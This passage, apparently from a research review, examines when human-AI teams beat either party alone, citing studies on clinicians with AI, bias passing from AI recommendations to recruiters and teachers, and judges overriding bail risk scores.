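In the four failures, the clinicians seem to have gone wrong mostly by rejecting good advice, rather than through the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues propose, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. By the paper's own counts, the clinicians kept their answer in about 85 percent or more of the cases that only they had right, but accepted the AI's answer in just 16 to 41 percent of the cases that only it had right. The order of work may have contributed, because clinicians who have already committed to an answer have to admit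 a mistake before they can change it.

Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The other two used a real one, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, and in both the joint decision beat the better party alone. Two studies are too few to show that using a real AI makes a difference. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, came from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

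Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that settling disagreements by following whichever party is more confident can go wrong even when both parties are calibrated. Being calibrated means, for example, that of all the families to which a call screener gives a 90 percent risk, 90 percent really do have a child in danger.

Suppose that a screener and a model each estimate the risk for the same 200 families.

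| Number of families | Screener's estimate | Model's estimate | Families with a child in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 90 | 40% | 40% | 40 |

The screener gives a 90 percent risk to 100 families, 90 of which have a child in danger, and a 40 percent risk to another 100, 40 of which have a child in danger. The screener is therefore calibrated, and so is the model. If each flags every family with a risk above 50 percent, each judges 150 families correctly. But an estimate of 90 percent is more confident than one of 40 percent, so following the more confident party means flagging all 20 families on which they disagree. All 20 are safe, so the joint decision is correct for only 140 families, fewer than for either party alone.

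The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or no. A rule that never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the cases are like, has to follow the same party every time. Averaging the two estimates can therefore do worse than the less accurate party, and so can majority voting among several parties.

The one exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. It is then always safe to follow that party, but a probability of 95 percent is not enough. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. This is close to Meehl's advice about broken legs. However, people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

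The theorem assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad and that nobody has records of how the two parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth, so it does not show that complementarity is rare. With such records, the county in the example could learn that a family is safe when the two parties disagree. Flagging only the families that both consider high-risk would be right 160 times, more than either party alone. Deferral systems learn from such records, but a call screener looking at a single score usually has none.

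### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a doctor reads a chest X-ray and thinks pneumonia is likely. An AI reads the same X-ray and agrees, and the doctor becomes much more confident, although the AI may have added very little information. The mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence is called correlation neglect.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out when this mistake cancels the benefit of advice. In their model, a person estimates a quantity, such as how severe a disease is, and the aim is to minimize the average squared error. The person and the AI each have some of the available clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

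The model measures the strength of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case, τ_H the precision of the person's evidence, τ_A the precision of the AI's, and T the sum of all three. A person who double-counts the shared clues has an expected squared error of

1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is what the error would be if the two opinions were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. The error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone.

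For example, let τ₀ and τ_H both equal 1, and let 60 percent of the AI's clues be ones that the person already has.

| Strength of the AI's evidence (τ_A) | Error of person alone | Error of AI alone | Error of person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 |

The person decides slightly worse with the weak AI than alone. When the AI is as strong as the person, the two together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. A stronger AI does better alone than with the person. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps. With these values of τ₀ and τ_H, complementarity is impossible when the overlap is above three quarters, however strong the AI is.

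In this model, a strong enough AI always does better alone, because the model assumes that people never learn to stop double-counting. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI. The model also assumes that people know exactly how reliable they and the AI are, and that the overlap stays the same as the AI improves. Nobody knows the overlap in most real jobs, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

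The best-known evidence that professionals make this mistake comes from an experiment that Rajpurkar ran with Agarwal and two other economists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. The predictions did not consistently improve them and, as Amin and colleagues note, made some worse.

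The economists traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and they did not allow for the overlap between the two. The model includes only the second mistake. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless training or better design can correct both mistakes, a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. Rajpurkar's later proposal to separate the two roles builds on this result. The average may also hide large differences between people. AXIS Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* describes work from Rajpurkar's laboratory in which AI tools affected individual radiologists differently.

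Overlapping errors can also make it hard for a careful person to benefit from advice. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who believes that an AI is somewhat informative but does not know how accurate it is. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's or tend to go the opposite way, the person can use its predictions cautiously in a way that is sure to reduce their average error. If the two tend to err in the same direction, the person can be sure of a benefit only when the AI is informative enough, or their own judgement poor enough, to make up for the overlap.

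Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. On questions about future events, the correlation was 0.96, where 1 would mean the errors rise and fall exactly together. On predictions of how 43 social-science experiments turned out, it was 0.22. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Telling the model to argue against the usual view lowered the two correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. No other prompt made either correlation negative, and even at −0.34 the gain from combining the predictions was small.

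### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the experiments gave 370 results in total.

To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. On average, people and AI together scored 0.64 above people working alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone, with a confidence interval from 0.39 below to 0.07 below.

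If the law requires a person to decide, an agency can't use AI alone, and it may only be able to ask that the person decide better with AI than without it. If the agency is free to automate the decision, it should also compare the person and AI together with AI alone.

Results varied widely around the average. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination scored 0.27 below the better party. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 above. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) presents creative work as promising for this reason. But only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks, and the gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is better established.

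The relative strength of the two parties made a larger difference. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One experiment showed both patterns in two tasks with the same design and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

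Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust advice about it. That may be true, but a habit of favouring one's own answer would produce the same pattern. If the caseworker in the first example accepts 35 percent of the model's sole successes and corrects 85 percent of its errors, roughly as the clinicians did in two of the endoscopy studies, the joint decision is right 83.75 times on average. That is worse than the model's 85. If the two parties' sole successes are swapped, so that the caseworker has 15 and the model 10, the same habits make the joint decision right 86.25 times, which beats the caseworker's 85. The hotel reviews fit this explanation less well, because people there must have accepted much of the AI's advice to get from 55 to 69 percent.

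The meta-analysis has several limits. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, and they often used laboratory tasks that may not resemble real work. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work into separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The researchers also left out tasks that people and AI can do only together, because neither can be scored alone on them.

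Explanations and confidence ratings from the AI made no significant difference on average, although a later reanalysis stresses the role of feedback. Much of the variation remains unexplained, so the average of −0.23 does not reliably predict the result in any particular hospital or welfare office.

### Doctors with language models

Trials of doctors using language models began to appear after the period the meta-analysis covers. These models can read a whole case history and discuss it, so they might work better with a doctor than a program that gives only a score would.

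The first well-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), had discouraging results. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work on up to six written cases, and half of them could use a language model as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review article, reports that the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who had the model made little use of answers that were better than their own.

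Later trials found clearer benefits. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied 70 clinicians to test an AI system built for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85 percent for clinicians who received the AI's opinion first, 82 percent for those who received it second, and 75 percent for those with only their usual resources.

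The AI's second opinion was often less independent than it seemed, so a clinician who took its agreement as confirmation would be counting their own opinion twice. The researchers had told the AI to reason independently, but when it answered after the clinician, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of the cases they checked, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. When it answered first, the figure was 3 percent.

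The largest gain was in diagnosing rare diseases, with which few doctors have much experience. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned doctors from 28 Chinese hospitals to use internet search either alone or with RaDaR, a model trained on rare diseases. Each doctor diagnosed five cases. Among the 76 who finished, accuracy was 49 percent with RaDaR and 28 percent without it, and both groups took just under four minutes per case. Before any help, the groups had scored 13 and 12 percent.

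This shows that the model helped doctors, but not that doctors using the model did better than the model alone, because the trial compared them only with other doctors. Doctors using RaDaR were also highly confident in 66 percent of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27 percent for doctors using internet search alone, and a confident doctor is less likely to order the test that would reveal the mistake.

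Other studies of rare diseases had similar results but weaker designs. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior doctors' accuracy rose from 59 to 83 percent after a model helped them, and less experienced doctors' accuracy rose from 42 to 69 percent. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors answered the same five cases three times, and the significant differences between junior and senior doctors disappeared once they had seen a model's suggestions. Neither study compared these doctors with a separate group that had no help, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the cases again.

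The form of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which doctors with a model's advice did better overall than doctors without it. But those who saw only the model's standard answer, or a list of possible diagnoses, did not do significantly better.

Clinical reviews more often find that AI helps doctors than that the two together outperform the better one alone (complementarity). *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which covers 52 studies of medical AI, reports that teams of clinicians and AI rarely achieve full complementarity and that junior clinicians gain more than senior ones. It also reports larger benefits when clinicians see the case and the AI's output together than when they record a judgement first. That fits the low acceptance rates in the four studies where clinicians answered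 first and did worse than the AI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed studies of language models and found that, where the model was also tested alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the result.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative recent test of all three options in *First, do NOHARM*, which they have since extended with a randomised study from April 2026. They took 100 cases based on real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists, such as whether a cancer patient could continue a drug after a severe reaction. Each of 101 American doctors wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two using a chat with GPT-5.4 (a later OpenAI model), and two using anything they liked. An automated grader compared each plan with a list of actions that specialists had rated,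 and gave more weight to errors that could cause serious harm.

Doctors did better when they had access to AI, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Some hardly used it. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left good recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added to their own plans every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice. This means the doctors knew useful things that GPT-5.4 had not suggested, so complementarity was possible even with a model that was stronger overall.

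The rule that would have achieved it is simple because it requires no judgement about which advice to accept. It works for treatment plans because a plan can include both parties' suggestions, whereas a yes-or-no decision allows only one. It also depends on the advice being mostly good, since adding all of the model's suggestions would include the harmful ones.

The gap between doctors and AI may also be smaller in practice than in these scores. Most of the AI systems' serious errors were omissions, and the grader counted an action as missing unless the plan explicitly included it. A busy doctor who always tells patients to come back if they get worse may not write that advice down.

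## Do reviewers remove a machine's bias or pass it on?

Decisions made jointly by a person and an AI can be right more often than those made by either alone, yet still go wrong mostly for one group. Supporters of human review expect reviewers to notice this pattern and correct it. Findings from studies of hiring, lending, grading and admissions seem to conflict on whether reviewers do this, partly because the studies compare joint decisions with different baselines.

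Suppose an employer has equally qualified male and female applicants. A machine working alone would invite men to interview 20 percentage points more often than women. Recruiters would favour men by 5 points when working alone and by 12 when they see the machine's recommendations. Their review therefore leaves 8 points less bias than the machine's decisions alone, but 7 points more than their own unaided decisions. If the same recruiters would favour men by only 6 points with a fairer machine, the employer could halve the remaining gap by switching to it.

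The right comparison depends on the employer's choice. An employer that plans to automate hiring anyway needs to know whether reviewers improve on the machine's decisions. One that has not yet bought a system should ask whether it would make its recruiters more biased. One that is choosing between two systems should test both with the same recruiters.

### Adding a biased machine to people's decisions

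In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how a racially biased system affects people who screen résumés. The University of Washington team recruited 575 people in the United States online and got usable data from 528. Participants screened candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, and had four minutes per job to choose three of five men to interview. Two of the men were white, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The other four had work histories of similar quality, and their names and student groups signalled their race.

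Participants first chose without any AI. They then saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was balanced, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The moderate bias matched the rates at which three real language models preferred white candidates, or reversed them. The severe bias recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. These are the results for the eight high-status jobs:

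| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The 90 percent figure makes the effect look more extreme than it was, because participants had to choose three of the four suitable candidates, so favouring white candidates meant picking both of them and one other. With a severe bias in their favour, a white candidate's chance of an interview rose from about 75 to 95 percent and a non-white candidate's fell from about 75 to 55 percent, which is still a large gap between people with similar records.

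Participants in the study were even-handed on their own and with balanced recommendations, but became biased when the recommendations were biased. They removed none of the machine's bias when it was moderate, and only about ten percentage points when it was severe.

The design did make it easy to follow the AI. Because the suitable candidates were about equally good, the résumés gave participants little reason to reject a recommendation. Participants also received the same pay whatever they chose, and their choices didn't affect whether anyone got a job.

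Wilson and colleagues also tried a bias-awareness exercise, randomly assigning participants to take an implicit association test either before or after screening the résumés. In this test, people quickly sort words and pictures, and their reaction times indicate how closely they associate race with social status. Many employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first shifted participants' choices away from stereotypes by about 13 percent. For example, they favoured Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs.

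The evidence for this exercise is weak. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but no comparison between specific groups was significant. The effect also included choices made with balanced recommendations or no recommendations, so the test may have reduced stereotyping in general without helping people resist a biased machine. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their decisions.

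### Giving the same people a fairer machine

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public do two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, each person received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to, based on age, gender, nationality, education, income and an interview score. Good choices earned the professionals a few euros, depending on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved or how much that applicant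 had repaid.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems trained on the applicants' results. The "generic" system used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans more mildly. The "fair" system left both out, which lowered accuracy from about 91 or 92 percent to 85 percent. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

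Despite this warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the system.

Even this slight influence changed who benefited. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into a preference for men. The professionals also favoured Germans, and the fair system did not reduce that, possibly because they had rated nationality as more important than gender before they started.

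The researchers had worried that prejudiced professionals might use even a fair system's grades as a baseline and adjust them more precisely to suit themselves. They found no sign of this, since the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

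The experiment supports choosing a fairer system, at least for gender, and gives no reason to expect reviewers to correct a biased one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, adds that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. This claim is harder to establish, because the researchers did not compare the professionals' choices with those the generic system would have made alone. The professionals followed that system so loosely that they probably weakened its preference for men, even though they treated women worse than they would have without it.

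Making an AI's recommendations fairer may not change reviewers' strong preferences. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people chose candidates from AI shortlists that the researchers had balanced for gender. Gender bias fell in some professions but persisted in others, where people strongly preferred one gender.

### Reviewing a real shortlist

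Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts 15 to 25 people. Since 2023, an AI system has offered a list of 100 candidates at the start. Recruiters can check this list or skip it, and can still search the database themselves. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters. The study covers 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025.

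Kaya and Bogers measure fairness as the share of women with CVs online whom the recruiters contacted, divided by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means recruiters contacted women and men at the same rate. Suppose the database held 50,000 women and 50,000 men, and recruiters contacted 400 of the women and 500 of the men. The shares would be 0.8 percent and 1 percent, and the ratio would be 0.8. Under a rule of thumb from American employment regulators, any ratio below 0.8 is unacceptable, although the rule may not apply in Europe.

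| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, where recruiters checked the list | 0.71 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| – those chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – those found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |

The comparison with the machine alone is the most reliable because it covers the same vacancies. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.71. The recruiters raised it to 0.85, partly by choosing from the list and partly by running their own searches, but they were still less likely to contact women than men.

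Recruiters who checked the list also did slightly better than those who skipped it, even though the list was the least balanced source of candidates. This may reflect differences between the vacancies, since recruiters chose when to skip the list, often because of the industry or the difficulty of the job. Kaya and Bogers think seeing the list first may have improved the later searches, but they cannot say how.

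It is also unclear how recruiters corrected an imbalance without seeing anyone's gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have aimed for variety, consciously or not. The balance does seem to have been better where recruiters paid closer attention. Among recruiters who checked the list, the ratio was 0.73 for candidates whose summaries they saw, 0.78 for those whose details they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. The AI may instead have learned, from the period when recruiters could still see names and photographs, to favour men. Recruiters who read CVs only for relevant experience would then have undone some of that bias without trying to.

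The ratio measures a disparity, which may have causes other than discrimination. Because it counts everyone with a CV online, a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated all electricians alike. But the mix of vacancies cannot explain the whole disparity. Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters contacted men at a higher rate in about 85 percent of 87 job categories, including childcare, where most of the CVs belonged to women.

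Better balance did not seem to make the shortlists less useful, since candidates were no less likely to respond positively when recruiters contacted a more balanced group. But Jobindex has no data on whom the companies hired, so the study cannot show whether the balance lasted until the job offer.

### Wrong marks and arbitrary scores

Reviewers can also pass on errors that have nothing to do with group membership. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers correct a wrong mark less when they think it came from an AI. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or to an AI. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the right mark. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the proposed mark was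 either too harsh or too lenient.

The study's "grading fairness gap" is the distance between the teacher's final mark and the correct one. It does not measure differences between groups of pupils. If the correct mark is 8 and the teacher raises a mark of 5 to 7, the gap is 1.

| Proposed mark | Average gap, attributed to a colleague | Average gap, attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.38 | 1.58 |
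| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the mark came from an AI rather than a colleague. The raw difference is 0.2 points. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, the estimate is 0.3 points, which is 22 percent of the gap for a colleague's mark. When the mark was too lenient, the difference could easily be due to chance.

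Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, therefore fits only the harsh marks. Much of the error was also unrelated to the label. Teachers left a gap of well over a point even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, and the largest gaps came from lenient marks.

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how competent the teachers thought the AI was. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because teachers on average rated the AI as less able than a colleague. They also gave these ratings only after marking, so the marks may have influenced the ratings.

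The experiment compares two labels on the same mistake, so it cannot show whether teachers would have marked more fairly without a proposed mark. If an AI marked one group more harshly, teachers might leave more of that unfairness in place than if a colleague had caused it. A registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, is designed to test group bias more directly. It randomly varies the name on a pupil's work and whether the teacher has no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or an assistant set up to give fair or harsh guidance.

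In a 2022 field experiment by Lee and colleagues, admissions officers at a selective American university saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. The researchers built two versions of the model with the same method but different years of past applications. The versions were about equally accurate, yet they gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. Officers saw one of the two scores at random and did not know which version had produced it.

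Where the two scores differed, the admission rate was 0.4 percentage points higher when the higher score was shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers can rule out an effect larger than about one point. But only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so even a one-point increase would raise their chances by about a quarter. The researchers also found no clear effect among applicants with a score of 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had much better chances of admission.

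One of the models gave somewhat higher scores to applicants from under-represented minorities and applicants who were the first in their families to go to college. Showing officers its scores did not detectably change these groups' chances. But the experiment only tests whether officers pass on arbitrary differences between two scores. Both models learned from the university's past decisions, so if those decisions had disadvantaged a group, both models might do so too, and comparing their scores would not reveal it.

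Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers paid the scores little attention or used them but ignored modest differences. A university that wanted officers to correct a biased score would need to know, because officers who barely look at a score avoid its errors without noticing them.

### How people pick up a machine's bias

Working with a machine can change a person's own judgement, which the comparisons so far treat as fixed. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In one, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on those answers, and it answered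 "sad" 65 percent of the time.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. In the extreme case, the faces give no clue to the answers, and 53 percent of the answers are "sad". A program that labels a random 53 percent of faces "sad" will then match about 50 percent of the answers (0.53² + 0.47²), while one that labels every face "sad" will match 53 percent, so training favours the second. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on random answers with this slight bias towards "sad", it labelled every face "sad". When they trained it on almost entirely correct answers with the same bias, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

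Another group of people then judged new sets of faces, saw the biased classifier's answer to each and had a chance to change their own. Even the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's became more biased. They answered "sad" 50 percent of the time before they began working with it and 61 percent of the time in the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change. They also changed their answer in 11 percent of disagreements, compared with 33 percent for those who saw the classifier's answers.

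People also learned from accurate machines. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An accurate program reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A program that overstated the figure by about 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a longer follow-up with different people. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found that the two had about the same influence.

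They also tested a social stereotype with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 percent showed white men. They report that seeing such pictures increased people's bias about who was likely to be a financial manager.

Most of these tasks involved hundreds of quick judgements, so the effect may be weaker when a recruiter spends ten minutes on each candidate. If it does carry over to recruitment, it complicates the comparison with people working alone, because an employer that switches off a biased system after two years and tests its recruiters without it may be testing judgements the system has already changed.

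Some researchers expect the effect to build up. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biased output shapes people's decisions, which then become training data for the next model. Part of this cycle may have occurred at Jobindex if its AI did learn from recruiters who could see names and photographs. But training on people's decisions could also correct a model's bias. Jobindex did not retrain its AI during the study, so the recruiters' more balanced choices could not improve it.

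The later evidence is mixed. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups passed along and revised stories. The stories lost variety in AI-only groups, while groups that included people balanced variety and creativity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in networks of both people and AI. Neither finding concerns bias against a group, but both suggest that people can sometimes counter the effects of AI rather than just absorb them.

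### Why the results differ

Whether reviewers remove a bias depends partly on how strong it is, because a moderate bias is hard to see in a single case. Suppose a recruiter reviews four shortlists and three of them favour white candidates. A system with no racial preference would produce at least three such shortlists about 31 percent of the time, so the recruiter has little reason to be suspicious. The employer could detect the bias across hundreds of shortlists, but individual reviewers rarely see those records. This may be why participants in Wilson and colleagues' study copied the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted only the severe one.

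Reviewers also resist a machine's bias better when it takes a familiar form. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. In their own experiment, some participants said the AI's advice had not been important to them. Their choices changed by only about 4 percent when severe bias matched common stereotypes, such as favoring white candidates for high-status jobs, but by about 49 percent when it ran the other way. They may have been watching for stereotypical bias and missed the reverse.

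Reviewers also differ in what they can do about a poor recommendation. The Danish recruiters could search the whole database, and the candidates they found by searching were the most balanced group. Wilson and colleagues' participants could choose from only five candidates, and the Italian and German professionals had to choose between two. Searching explains only part of the Danish result, though, because recruiters also improved the balance when they chose from the AI's list.

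The last difference is between simulated and real decisions. Biased recommendations had their strongest effect in the résumé experiment, where nobody's job was at stake and the candidates were deliberately similar. The Danish recruiters and American admissions officers were judging real people and followed the machine less closely, but they also had more information, and the admissions office presented its score as a rough guide. The Italian and German professionals followed their systems only loosely in an experiment with small rewards, so people can depart from a machine's advice even when little is at stake. Real stakes also don't ensure that people depart from it fairly, since overrides by judges and child-welfare workers have widened racial disparities in some places and narrowed them in others.

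## What happens when judges and welfare workers can override a score?

Judges and child-welfare staff often override risk scores, and their decisions can put people in jail or lead to a family being investigated. Studies of these decisions avoid the main weakness of laboratory experiments, which is that participants' answers have little consequence. But it is much harder to tell whether an override was right in a real case than in an experiment.

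### Two obstacles to judging an override

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 and jails the other 40, partly because those 40 seemed drunk or threatening in court. Police later arrest six of the 60, or 10 percent. An analyst who assumes the same rate for the people in jail will expect four more arrests if an algorithm releases everyone. If the judge was right that those 40 were riskier, the true number might be 20. The analyst can see outcomes only for the people the judge released, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

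Judges also have aims other than preventing crime, which creates what researchers call the omitted payoff problem. A judge may jail a low-risk defendant because the offence was serious, or spare a high-risk 19-year-old because young people seem less to blame. An analyst who looks only at predicted risk will count both decisions as mistakes.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues, is the best-known attempt to get round both obstacles. It used cases from New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so other aims mattered less. Cases also reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Because the researchers knew how defendants released by lenient judges later behaved, they could work out which of them an algorithm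 would have jailed to match a stricter judge's jailing rate, and what jailing them would have prevented.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that using the algorithm could have cut crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, using it could have reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without any rise in crime. Racial disparities would have fallen too.

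Much of the gain came from consistency. The judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it copied their habits without their day-to-day variation.

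The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Handing the decisions where they made these mistakes to an algorithm improved the results, but whether to hand over every decision depends on how bad each kind of error is.

Both studies describe an algorithm that decides by itself, so they cannot show what happens when a judge sees a score and is free to ignore it.

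### Two trials of a bail score

The first randomised trial of such a score in a real court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation to either release the defendant on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

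Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They considered two kinds of error: releasing someone who then got into trouble, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but random assignment makes it possible to measure how the total number of errors changes.

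Let q be the share of defendants who would get into trouble if released without cash bail, b the share who receive cash bail, and r the share whom the judge releases and who then get into trouble. The wrongful releases are r. Of the people who receive cash bail, q − r would have got into trouble, so the unnecessary bail decisions are b − (q − r). The total is

r + b − (q − r) = 2r + b − q.

Nobody knows q. But the two groups are alike apart from chance, so q is the same in both and disappears when one total is subtracted from the other:

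change in errors = 2 × (change in r) + (change in b).

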